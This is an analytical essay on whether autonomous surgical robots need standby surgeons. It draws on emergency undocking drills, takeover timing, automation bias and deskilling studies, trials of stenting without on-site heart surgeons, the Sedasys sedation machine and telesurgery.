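Both have a success rate of 98.8%. They are equally safe for a typical patient, who shouldn't avoid B just because the emergencies sound frightening, since the average already includes them. But few patients are typical. B is the better choice for someone young and healthy with no earlier operations, while someone whose abdomen is full of scar tissue should choose A, because the risk with B would be almost four times as high.

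Patients who believe their own case is different are sometimes right. They have good reason to distrust the average success rate if the difference makes an emergency more likely or harder to deal with, as three previous abdominal operations would. A general feeling of being unusual is not such a reason.

Autonomous robots, if they come, could easily resemble surgeon B. A machine doesn't tire and can repeat a practised movement very precisely, but its makers will have few examples of rare accidents to train it on. If B could hand every emergency to A, and A did as well as usual, the pair would harm 4 patients in 1,000 instead of 12. This is the strongest statistical argument for having a surgeon available, but it assumes that A arrives in time and knows what has happened so far.

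The same scepticism ought to apply to human surgeons. Patients seldom know how their own surgeon has handled emergencies, and a surgeon who has done an operation 100 times may have met only one or two emergencies. But the profession has dealt with them for generations, and trainees learn from seniors who have handled them, whereas an autonomous robot would start without that history.

### Explanations, recommendations and backup plans

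Information seems to help somewhat. The factual passage that Brar and colleagues gave their British respondents raised comfort only slightly. *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* reports that outpatients in Ireland who had heard of robotic surgery rated its risk at 4.7 out of 10, against 5.8 for those who hadn't, and expected better results from it. Knowing more may have caused the difference, or people who like new technology may read more about it.

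How comfortable people say they feel in a questionnaire is a poor guide to how anxious they will be on the morning of an operation. Participants in Nashville said that information about how the robot had been tested could help them feel more prepared and less anxious, but they were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical robot. A randomised trial would be much more convincing. Researchers could give some patients the usual consent discussion and others a video about the robot and what the team does if it fails, then measure anxiety and trust shortly before surgery. They should also test what patients understood, since a soothing video might lower anxiety without teaching patients anything.

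A doctor's recommendation may reassure patients more than a good success rate does. In the Saudi survey by Khonsur and colleagues, 56% of respondents trusted robotic surgery less than traditional surgery, yet a majority said they would have it if their physician advised it. A patient who can't interpret a success rate can reasonably rely on a doctor who can, provided the doctor knows how the robot performs in difficult cases and has no stake in its use.

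Mentioning a backup plan can calm patients whether or not the plan is any good. Patients who hear that "a surgeon will be available" will probably picture one at the bedside. A useful description would include who takes over, where that person will be, how long they need to start operating, how often the team has practised the handover, and which events the plan can't cover. A patient could decide to go elsewhere because of these details, which is a fair sign that the description informs patients rather than just calming them.

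Some patients would find such a description alarming, just as some of the Dutch respondents took the technician's presence as proof that the robot was unreliable. Hospitals might then be tempted to stay vague. But patients might then feel equally reassured whether the surgeon was in the room and practised the handover every month, or was twenty minutes away and had never used the robot. If so, their relief would not show whether anyone could help them in time.

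## Can a standby surgeon take over in time?

A surgeon who is in the room and following the operation can probably start treating a sudden bleed in under a minute. One who has to come from elsewhere in the building may need five minutes or more. Nobody appears to have timed a standby surgeon taking over from a robot operating by itself, so these estimates combine measurements from emergency drills with assumptions. Even a surgeon who responds quickly may misread the situation, or trust the robot when it is wrong, because they haven't been operating.

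### The steps of a rescue

If a clip slips off the artery while a robot is removing a gallbladder by itself, the rescue has up to seven steps: notice the blood, alert a surgeon, reach the patient or a console, understand what has happened, undock the arms, open the abdomen and repair the vessel. Undocking and opening are needed only if the robot's instruments can't stop the bleeding.

The most detailed guidance on the later steps is in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, by Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026). They asked 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and first assistants, what a team should do. Thirty-five had been through at least one emergency undocking. At least 80% of those voting agreed on each of 37 statements.

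If the team has time to follow a sequence, the surgeon declares the emergency aloud and names any robot arm that is holding the bleeding vessel, and the team repeats it back. That arm stays in place until somebody controls the bleeding another way, with a keyhole instrument or through an open incision. If nobody can control the bleeding, or the heart has stopped, the team removes all the instruments immediately. The surgeon may then use a rapid antiseptic instead of scrubbing fully. A bedside assistant with the right training may open the abdomen and pack it with gauze before the surgeon gets there.

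Ryan and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this protocol, and it assumes that a surgeon is at the console. In the most urgent cases, the bedside team should wait for that surgeon's explicit instruction before removing instruments, a rule that 98% supported. If the robot is autonomous and the surgeon is on call, nobody is at the console to give that instruction. The panel also didn't settle who takes over a role when the assigned person is missing. A hospital that relied on standby surgeons would need to give someone in the room the authority to begin.

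### What the drills measured

Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues ran drills with six surgical teams in Massachusetts (*Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, 2024). The surgeon deliberately cut the pulmonary artery in a manikin containing a pig's heart and lungs, with imitation blood flowing through them, and the team had to convert to open surgery. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues simulated a cardiac arrest in Dresden with two makes of robot (*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, 2026).

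| Drill | Interval | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut artery | Decision to convert until the surgeon is scrubbed at the bedside | 132 s | 90–193 s |
| Cut artery | Order to undock until all arms are stowed | 71 s | 31–214 s |
| Cut artery | First instrument out until last instrument out | 216 s | 89–266 s |
| Cardiac arrest | Undocking a da Vinci | 21 s | 18–26 s |
| Cardiac arrest | Undocking a Hugo | 41 s | 30–51 s |

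The intervals in the first drill overlap, so they can't be added together. The last instrument probably came out so late because one instrument had to keep pressing on the artery. Undocking may have been faster in Dresden because a team responding to a cardiac arrest doesn't have to hold a vessel.

In the bleeding drill, undocking the robot usually took less time than getting a scrubbed surgeon to the bedside, even though that surgeon was in the same room, a few steps away.

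Real rescues are likely to be slower. The same Dresden staff had needed an average of four minutes to undock a da Vinci from patients when there was no emergency. In Massachusetts, only three surgeons took part, each with two teams. They had cut the artery themselves, so they didn't have to notice the bleeding or find its source. The drills therefore measure fairly well how long a rescue takes once the surgeon knows what is wrong, but they provide almost no evidence about how long it takes to find out, which is where a standby surgeon would lose the most time.

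### One bleeding artery and three surgeons

The time estimates below are for the gallbladder case, with a supervising surgeon at a console in the room, a standby surgeon elsewhere in the building, and a remote surgeon waiting near a console in another city. The 132 seconds for scrubbing comes from Bludevich and colleagues. The 10 seconds for taking the controls is the slow end of the 3 to 10 seconds that *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports for an industrial robot, over 20 trials. All the other times are assumptions.

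| Step | Supervising, in the room | Standby, in the building | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the bleeding | 15 s (assumed) | 30 s (assumed) | 30 s (assumed) |
| Alert the surgeon | 0 s | 30 s (assumed) | 15 s (assumed) |
| Reach a console | 0 s | 180 s (assumed) | 30 s (assumed) |
| Understand the situation | 15 s (assumed) | 60 s (assumed) | 60 s (assumed) |
| Take the controls | 10 s (industrial robot) | 10 s (industrial robot) | 10 s (industrial robot) |
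| *First attempt to grip the vessel* | *after 40 s* | *after 5 min 10 s* | *after 2 min 25 s* |
| Try to stop the bleeding with the robot | 60 s (assumed) | 60 s (assumed) | 60 s (assumed) |
| Scrub and reach the bedside while the team undocks | 132 s (drill) | 132 s (drill) | Impossible |
| Open the abdomen | 60 s (assumed) | 60 s (assumed) | Someone else must do it |
| *Surgeon's hand on the vessel* | *after 4 min 52 s* | *after 9 min 22 s* | *Never* |

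The last two steps together take 192 seconds. In planning a future trial, Ryan and colleagues assume a similar time, 180 seconds, from declaring the emergency to reaching the patient, but their figure is also a guess.

How dangerous these delays are depends on the vessel. Assuming the artery loses 100 ml a minute, the patient has lost about 70 ml when the supervising surgeon first grips it and about 520 ml when the standby surgeon does. An adult has roughly five litres of blood, and the anaesthetist can replace some of what is lost, so most patients would survive the longer delay. A torn major vessel could lose a litre a minute, and the patient would then lose about five litres before the standby surgeon reached the controls.

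Travel takes up the largest part of the standby surgeon's response time. A surgeon waiting next door, 30 seconds away, would make the first attempt after 2 minutes 40 seconds. The surgeon could also skip the console and go straight to scrub while the team undocks the robot, and would then reach the vessel by hand after about seven minutes instead of nine.

But a trained assistant at the bedside would save the most time. If the assistant notices the bleeding within 30 seconds, has the robot undocked in another 71 and opens the abdomen in 60 more, packing can begin after about 2 minutes 40 seconds. By these estimates, that is long before the standby surgeon could reach the vessel through the robot. Packing gives the surgeon time to arrive, though it doesn't repair the artery. An assistant who can open an abdomen in an emergency would probably have to be a surgeon, or nearly one, so a hospital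 that wanted this protection would save less on staff than one might expect from the word "standby".

### Why someone who only watches may respond badly

The supervising surgeon's 40 seconds include only 15 to notice the bleeding and 15 to understand it. Someone who has watched a robot work smoothly for an hour may need longer.

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening in the operation well enough to act at once. Researchers often divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) places stopping acute bleeding in its most demanding class of surgical task, which requires all three as well as clinical and anatomical knowledge. Surgeons gain much of this awareness by operating. They know how firmly the tissue is attached and which structure they have just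 moved, while a surgeon who is only watching has to infer these things from the picture.

Even in ordinary robot-assisted surgery, people can lose awareness of what is happening. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons absorbed in the console can lose track of the room, and bedside staff may disengage because the robot leaves them less to do. Someone supervising an autonomous robot would have less to do than either, and so might disengage too.

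Most experiments on taking over from a machine concern cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. But a quick takeover isn't necessarily safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out. Silent failures are the worst. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 75% of drivers left their lane when the automation switched off without warning.

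Surgeons may well need longer than drivers to take over, because an abdomen is harder to read than a road, but nobody seems to have measured how long they need. The closest study, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, used a da Vinci console but had 15 licensed drivers take over a simulated car.

Some errors will be over before even an attentive surgeon can react. This risk comes first in the list that Agler presented for the FDA in August 2026. The robot in Seoul took as little as 15 seconds to lift a rabbit's appendix and cut it. Supervisors also have a good reason to hesitate, because robots often recover by themselves. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot. One participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed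 itself in that time. A supervisor who waited that long in Seoul could have let the robot finish the cut.

A surgeon who has time to intervene may still see no reason to. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own judgement. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine has given no warning. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that experiments on doctors have found both.

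In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%. In another study, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

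Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a hospital would tolerate, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Rarer errors could make the problem worse, since people would have less reason to stay alert. Training may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong AI advice impaired the reasoning of doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. But that trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

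There is less evidence on surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 difficult heart-surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. Most ratings stayed the same, but 7.6% changed from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% changed the other way. So the surgeons had accepted plausible but faulty reasoning more often than they had rejected sound reasoning.

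This bias affects a supervising surgeon and a standby surgeon differently. The supervisor may watch the robot clip the wrong duct and assume the software has identified it correctly. A standby surgeon arrives without having seen the anatomy and depends on what the staff say and the screen shows. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert, so a mistaken briefing from a colleague could do as much harm as a mistaken label on the display.

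Agler's list also includes the opposite problem, users' rejection of the machine. A surgeon who takes over unnecessarily has to continue an operation the robot has half finished, which carries its own risks. All the remedies Agler suggests are forms of testing, including tests with users. One useful test would be to plant errors in simulated operations and count how many the supervisors catch in time and how often they interrupt a robot that is working correctly.

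### Does leaving the work to a machine erode skill?

Some of the Nashville patients worried that a surgeon who relied on the robot would forget how to operate. The best-known evidence for deskilling, which means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine, comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

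The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers, who told GI & Hepatology News that they hadn't expected so large a drop. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance on the AI was partly to blame.

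Sánchez considers the result an early signal rather than proof. The researchers didn't randomise anything, and the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of them got worse and three got better. Given the statistical uncertainty, the rate could still have fallen to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved these doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

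Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were working with the AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any loss of skill might disappear with practice. That would be reassuring for colonoscopy, but less so for standby surgeons. Their position is closer to that of the Polish doctors, because they would have to switch from supervising robots to operating by hand without a hundred practice cases first.

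Neither study provides much evidence about operating skill. Spotting growths depends on attention, and a decline within three months among doctors who had done thousands of procedures looks more like a change in how they watched the screen than a loss of knowledge. They also still did every colonoscopy by hand. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would no longer operate by hand and would do less of the watching too, so the loss of skill could be greater. It could also be slower, because practised movements may last longer than vigilance. The finding applies best to noticing trouble, which is also the supervisor's main job.

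Future standby surgeons may be a bigger worry than today's, who learned to operate before they began to supervise. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) warns that trainees who receive constant prompts may complete an operation without forming a lasting understanding of the anatomy, the order of steps and what to do when something fails. It proposes checking whether they can still perform without the guidance. A hospital could apply the same check to its standby surgeons every year.

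### Designing a better handover

Engineers and hospitals can make the surgeon's task easier, mainly by starting the handover earlier or by removing the need to hurry.

A robot could estimate its confidence in its next step and, when that falls below a threshold, hold still, alert the surgeon and show what it can't identify. Explicit requests help drivers take control of automated cars, and they may also overcome people's reluctance to interfere. When *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) tested a conversation robot without such prompts, nearly half of the human operators never stepped in, even when the conversation had obviously broken down.

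The surgeon has to be free to answer and must take every call seriously, which may be difficult because false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in one operation in 500 and flags 90% of these errors, but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other operations. Only about one alarm in 56 would be real. The design also fails completely when the software is confident and wrong, as it might be with the bile duct, because it then raises no alarm.

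*Pausing before irreversible steps* deals with that case better. The robot grips the duct, then stops and shows the surgeon which structure it has chosen. It clips or cuts only after the surgeon agrees. The surgeon doesn't have to react before a clip closes, and could do the check on a screen elsewhere in the hospital if the picture is good enough. But the check is worthless if the surgeon just approves the robot's answer. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before consulting an AI, so the surgeon should probably mark the duct before seeing the robot's choice. A pause can't help when a vessel tears unexpectedly.

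An automatic stop reacts to something measurable, such as excessive force or an arm outside its permitted area. Stopping is the safest response for most movements, but it can be dangerous if an arm is pressing on a bleeding vessel, because letting go restarts the bleeding and freezing may leave the team unable to reach the vessel. In Ryan and colleagues' final round, all 40 panel members who voted on this point wanted such an arm left in place at first. A stop should therefore end heat and cutting at once, but an instrument holding a vessel should usually keep holding it.

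Staff then have to free the patient from a machine that no longer moves. *Standardising robotic system setup* (2025), an expert consensus, notes that the patient cart can't be driven away while any arm is attached. Staff may need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws, and a manual lever to move the cart if the power has failed. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* (2026), seven of 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital had encountered an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures or an unstable system.

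A checklist can help when the fault is repairable, but someone has to be in the room to use it. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, a randomised trial of 31 surgeons and trainees by Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), a checklist cut the time needed to resolve one complex simulated fault by 43%.

In a remote takeover, the robot stops, the distant surgeon studies the picture, the system matches the surgeon's controls to the position of the instruments, and the surgeon begins to operate. *From the operating room to the cloud* (2026) predicts that remote surgeons will move from steering the instruments to supervising the robot and intervening when it departs from what they expect. Under the time budget above, they have a good chance of controlling a small bleed if they are waiting by the console and aren't supervising another emergency. They also need a reliable connection, working robotic arms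 and a local team that can open the abdomen.

All of these designs depend on people who have practised. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 20 simulated emergency conversions cut the time to convert by 55%. Most errors involved doing steps in the wrong order. In Dresden, the average time from cardiac arrest to chest compressions fell from 58 seconds in the first drill to 32 in the third, which was unannounced and took place three to five months later. The trained teams in Massachusetts completed 99% of the critical steps, against 90% for the untrained ones, but their surgeons reached the bedside no faster overall.

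Drills for standby surgeons would have to differ from these, because in both Dresden and Massachusetts the surgeon was at the console when the emergency began. The surgeon should start in an office down the corridor, without being told in advance the day of the drill or the problem, and timing should start when the bleeding starts. Some drills should combine two failures, as *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* did with a major bleed and a robot that couldn't be restarted. In others, the robot should clip the wrong duct without triggering an alarm, to test whether anyone calls the surgeon.

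## What has happened where doctors were kept on standby, or no longer required?

Most American states once allowed doctors to put stents into heart arteries only at hospitals with heart surgeons. In two trials, about as many patients survived at hospitals without heart surgeons as at hospitals with them, although the larger trial had slightly more repeat procedures at hospitals without them. Sedasys, a machine that sedated people for colonoscopy, was sold on the condition that an anaesthesia professional was on site. Its maker withdrew it about 17 months after it went on sale. In telesurgery, a local team backs up a surgeon who may be in another city. The first randomised trial of telesurgery went well but was small.

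### Heart stents without heart surgeons

To open a narrowed heart artery, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, inflates a balloon in the narrowing and usually leaves a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open. Doctors call this percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. PCI can damage the artery, and the patient may then need an emergency bypass, in which a surgeon opens the chest and routes blood around the blockage. Johns Hopkins University's *Randomized Comparison Angioplasty Outcomes at Hospitals With and Without On-site Cardiac Surgery*, the registry entry for one of the trials, gives this risk as the reason for the rule, which all the national heart organisations supported.

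The precaution made sense at the start, because five of the first 50 patients of Andreas Grüntzig, who pioneered the technique in the 1970s, needed an emergency bypass. By 2002 the rate was 0.15%, or about one patient in 670, according to *Outcomes of PCI at Hospitals with or without On-Site Cardiac Surgery* (Aversano, Lemmon and Liu, 2012). Cardiologists had gained experience by then, and stents let them hold open many arteries that would once have needed surgery.

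Some hospitals without heart surgeons were already using PCI for major heart attacks, because opening the artery quickly mattered more than having a surgeon nearby. It was less clear whether they should also offer it to patients who had time to travel. Those patients might need emergency surgery, and staff in small programmes might do too few procedures to become good at them.

Aversano and colleagues ran the C-PORT E trial from 2006 to 2011 at 60 hospitals without heart surgery, in ten states. They randomly assigned three-quarters of the patients to have PCI at those hospitals and a quarter to have it at a hospital with heart surgery. A smaller trial in Massachusetts, MASS COMM, used the same ratio. Jacobs, Normand and colleagues designed it with the state's health department, which wanted evidence for its own rules (*A Randomized Trial to Compare Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, 2013).

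Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In C-PORT E, the margin for deaths within six weeks was 0.4 percentage points. The researchers expected 0.8% of patients to die, so they were prepared to accept up to 50% more deaths. The margin was 1.8 percentage points for a combined count of deaths, major heart attacks and repeat procedures on the treated artery within nine months. MASS COMM used a broader count that included strokes. The risk under the new arrangement could be at most 1.5 times as high at 30 days and 1.3 times as high at 12 months.

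| Without heart surgeons on site, compared with having them | C-PORT E (Aversano and colleagues) | MASS COMM (Jacobs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18,867 | 3,691 |
| Early deaths (6 weeks or 30 days) | 0.9% v 1.0% | 0.7% v 0.3% |
| Combined count (9 or 12 months) | 12.1% v 11.2% | 17.3% v 17.8% |
| Repeat procedures (9 or 12 months) | 6.5% v 5.4% | 8.5% v 9.9% |
| Emergency bypass | 0.1% v 0.2% | 0.3% v 0.1% |

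The emergency that had justified the rule was too rare to compare between groups. In C-PORT E, 13 of the 14,010 patients who had PCI in the group without on-site surgeons needed an emergency bypass, and two of the 13 died. If on-site surgeons could have saved both, they would have prevented one death in about 7,000 procedures. The 13 don't include patients who died before reaching a surgeon, but the overall death rate does, and it was no higher without surgeons on site.

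The combined count is less reassuring. It was 0.92 points higher without surgeons (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.80), so the upper end lies exactly on the margin. That interval suits a one-sided test, and a conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 2.0 and cross the margin. When the researchers counted only patients who had PCI where they were supposed to, the difference grew to 1.64 points and the result failed the test. They regard the difference as small, and point out that recent stent trials had used margins of 1.5 to 3.5 points.

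Repeat procedures account for the difference. Aversano and colleagues suggest that doctors at newly started programmes succeeded less often the first time and were more conservative. PCI failed in 3.4% of patients in the group without on-site surgeons and 2.5% in the group with them. More practice might have helped with this, but it's not clear that a standby surgeon would have.

MASS COMM showed no such gap. NEJM Clinician notes that the rates of death and emergency bypass were several times higher without on-site surgeons, but the smaller group had only about three deaths, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospitals that wanted to offer PCI without on-site surgeons paid for MASS COMM, and the participating hospitals paid for C-PORT E. This funding is a reason for some caution, though deaths are hard to miscount.

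Neither trial tested having no backup. Each C-PORT E hospital had an agreement with a surgical hospital to take emergencies, and an ambulance service that expected to respond within 30 minutes. In the Massachusetts trial, patients had to be able to reach a surgeon within an hour, and each cardiologist had to do at least 75 procedures a year. Both trials excluded people with very weak hearts or an unprotected narrowing in the main left artery. Doctors in C-PORT E could also exclude anyone they thought too risky, and they excluded 2,298 people in all, about 11% of those who needed PCI. The organisers dropped 12 hospitals for doing too few procedures.

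In 2011, American guidelines gave non-emergency PCI without on-site surgery a Class IIb recommendation, meaning that doctors may consider it but its benefit is not well established. The American College of Cardiology's *MASS COMM* (2013) suggested reconsidering that grade for hospitals that met the MASS COMM trial's strict criteria. Aversano was more cautious about his own trial. When a conference moderator asked whether every hospital should now offer elective PCI, he said no, GI & Hepatology News reported. In 2023, the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions published a consensus statement on which patients can have PCI without surgeons on site, including at some outpatient centres.

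### Sedasys and the anaesthetist on site

The Sedasys machine gave propofol, a sedative, through a drip while a doctor-led team carried out a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach. The team set the dose rate, and Sedasys never raised it on its own. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and prompted the patient with a sound or vibration to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing began to fall, it paused the drug and restarted at a lower rate. If they fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

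Propofol acts quickly, but a little too much can turn sedation into general anaesthesia, and the patient may stop breathing. Its label therefore allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Sedasys was the first device that would let other staff give it for these procedures, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013).

In the main trial, the company randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedatives. Among those having a colonoscopy, oxygen fell too low in 5% with the machine and 15% without it, and no Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event. But 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of these patients did not respond properly even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle.

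FDA officials doubted that a team without anaesthesia training could manage such a patient. The company had proposed courses in handling over-sedation and keeping the airway open, but had not tested whether people who took them did better with real patients. When the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, it required training developed by outside experts, a team member whose only task was to manage the sedation, and an anaesthesia professional who was "immediately available", which it defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency.

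The FDA also set out two studies of patients in ordinary practice that the company could use to get the standby condition lifted. In one, with 866 patients, observers would record whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the condition in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing after the team had failed. The aim was to show with 99% confidence that this happened in no more than one case in 1,000. Two rescues would keep the condition in place, as would one caused by a fault in the training.

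Sedasys went on sale in October 2014. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon, withdrew it in March 2016, apparently before the FDA had lifted the condition. *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, reports that the company said it wanted to concentrate on other products.

### Did the standby condition sink it?

The requirement to have an anaesthetist on site may help explain why Sedasys failed, since a clinic that must have one there might as well let the anaesthetist give the drug. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* offers some support for this. William Landess, who ran anaesthesia services at a hospital group in South Carolina, said that some endoscopy centres had wanted to use the machine in place of an anaesthesia provider, which the requirement ruled out and which he called dangerous. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the American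 Society of Anesthesiologists, added that the wording was "a bit fuzzy", because it did not settle whether the anaesthetist should be in the room or a few minutes away. The FDA's definition includes the words "on site" but gives no number of minutes.

How endoscopy units were paid seems to have mattered more. A unit usually received one fixed payment for the procedure, including drugs and equipment, while an anaesthesia professional billed separately. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, but the insurer would get the savings from switching, and the unit would have to pay for the machine's disposable parts. The machine itself cost up to $200,000.

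The best evidence comes from Loma Linda University Medical Center in California, which first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient and later only for those who were hard to sedate by other means. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, told AORN that the machine took longer to set up, added to the cost of each case and brought no extra payment. The hospital cut back even though the standby condition would have cost it little, since a university hospital almost certainly has anaesthetists in the building already.

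Other explanations concern the product. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes the failure to the machine's design, because it could lower the dose but not raise it, worked too slowly for busy endoscopy units and could provide no more than moderate sedation. The FDA had also limited it to fairly healthy adults. *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, and also mentions opposition from anaesthesiologists and the machine's limits. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, from Becker's ASC Review, describes "tremendous pushback" from the profession, disappointing sales and a restructuring that was due to cut about 3,000 jobs.

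Yet the machine worked well for at least one large user, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,677 Sedasys patients there with 2,286 who had the usual drugs. Recovery took an average of 31 minutes with Sedasys and 46 with the usual drugs. Andrew Ross, who headed the hospital's gastroenterology section, said its staff had used the machine more than 8,000 times and that Ethicon's decision was "driven purely by economics".

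The most likely explanation is that hospitals had little financial reason to buy Sedasys, and that the standby condition made this worse by excluding clinics without an anaesthetist, where the machine might have been most useful. It is hard to know how many of those clinics would have bought one, because the company never sold it in the United States without the condition.

### When the surgeon is in another city

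In 2001, Jacques Marescaux and Michel Gagner, operating from New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 km away (EMJ, *The Future of Robotic Surgery*, 2026).

If the connection fails during such an operation, the remote surgeon can't see the operation or control the robot. The people beside the patient have to control any bleeding while they wait for the connection to return. If it doesn't return, a local surgeon must take over, either at a second console or by undocking the robot and operating by hand. But many remote hospitals lack a surgeon who can do all this. The Independent reports that the new trial's researchers hope telesurgery will help rural hospitals without specialist surgeons, and people in disaster and war zones. One compromise would be to have a local general surgeon who can stop bleeding and close the abdomen but would send the patient elsewhere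 to have a cancer operation finished.

That trial, led by Ye Wang of the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing, appeared in The BMJ in January 2026. Wang and colleagues enrolled 72 patients with prostate cancer or a kidney tumour at five Chinese hospitals between December 2023 and June 2024, BMJ Group reports. They randomly assigned half to telesurgery and half to ordinary robot-assisted surgery. They were prepared to accept a success rate up to ten percentage points lower with telesurgery. The estimated difference was two points, according to HealthDay's *Telesurgery Feasible for Urological Robotic Operations* (2026).

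The trial, with 72 patients, is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that it "establishes" that telesurgery is as reliable as local surgery. About 36 patients had telesurgery, and even if all of those operations had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. A trial this small is especially likely to miss lost connections. If one happened in every 200 operations, there would be about an 83% chance of seeing none in 36. The success rate also doesn't show how often the local team had to step in, because an operation that a local surgeon rescues may still count as a success. Reports of telesurgery should give the number of takeovers separately, with the reason for each.

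In the United States, telesurgery is still mostly a plan. The companies Kelly covers include XCath, which makes a robot for operating inside blood vessels and is chaired by Fred Moll, a co-founder of Intuitive. Stroke treatment would be a natural early use, since a patient may lose brain tissue on the way to a specialist. Because delay is also harmful in heart attacks, hospitals without heart surgeons began performing PCI for them before they were allowed to perform it for less urgent cases.

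### The humanoid robots in San Diego

Reports of surgery by humanoid robots in July 2026 made telesurgery sound much more advanced than it is. Curl (2026) covered the work at the University of California San Diego in the New York Sun, under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robots just helped perform live surgeries for the first time* reported that humans and robots had "worked together to save a life".

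These were the gallbladder operations on pigs mentioned earlier, so no human life was at stake. "Without doctors present" is also misleading, because surgeons were steering the robots, according to Curl's own summary. Neither headline identifies the people who stood beside the animals and would have had to act if a robot had stopped. The operations are evidence that surgeons can work through a humanoid robot, but not that a human patient would be safe without a surgeon in the room.

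### What carries over to an autonomous robot

In stenting, a cardiologist still performed the procedure and began treating a torn artery at once, with the heart surgeon as backup. An autonomous operation with no surgeon present would have neither. A closer match to C-PORT E would be a robot removing a gallbladder while a general surgeon supervises in the room, at a hospital with no specialist in repairing bile ducts. The trial gives some support to that arrangement, but none to an operation without any surgeon.

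The time limits for stenting don't suit robot-assisted surgery either. An hour's journey to a surgeon may be acceptable after stenting, because a cardiologist can often keep blood flowing in the meantime. But an abdominal artery bleeding at 100 ml a minute would lose six litres in that hour, more blood than most adults have.

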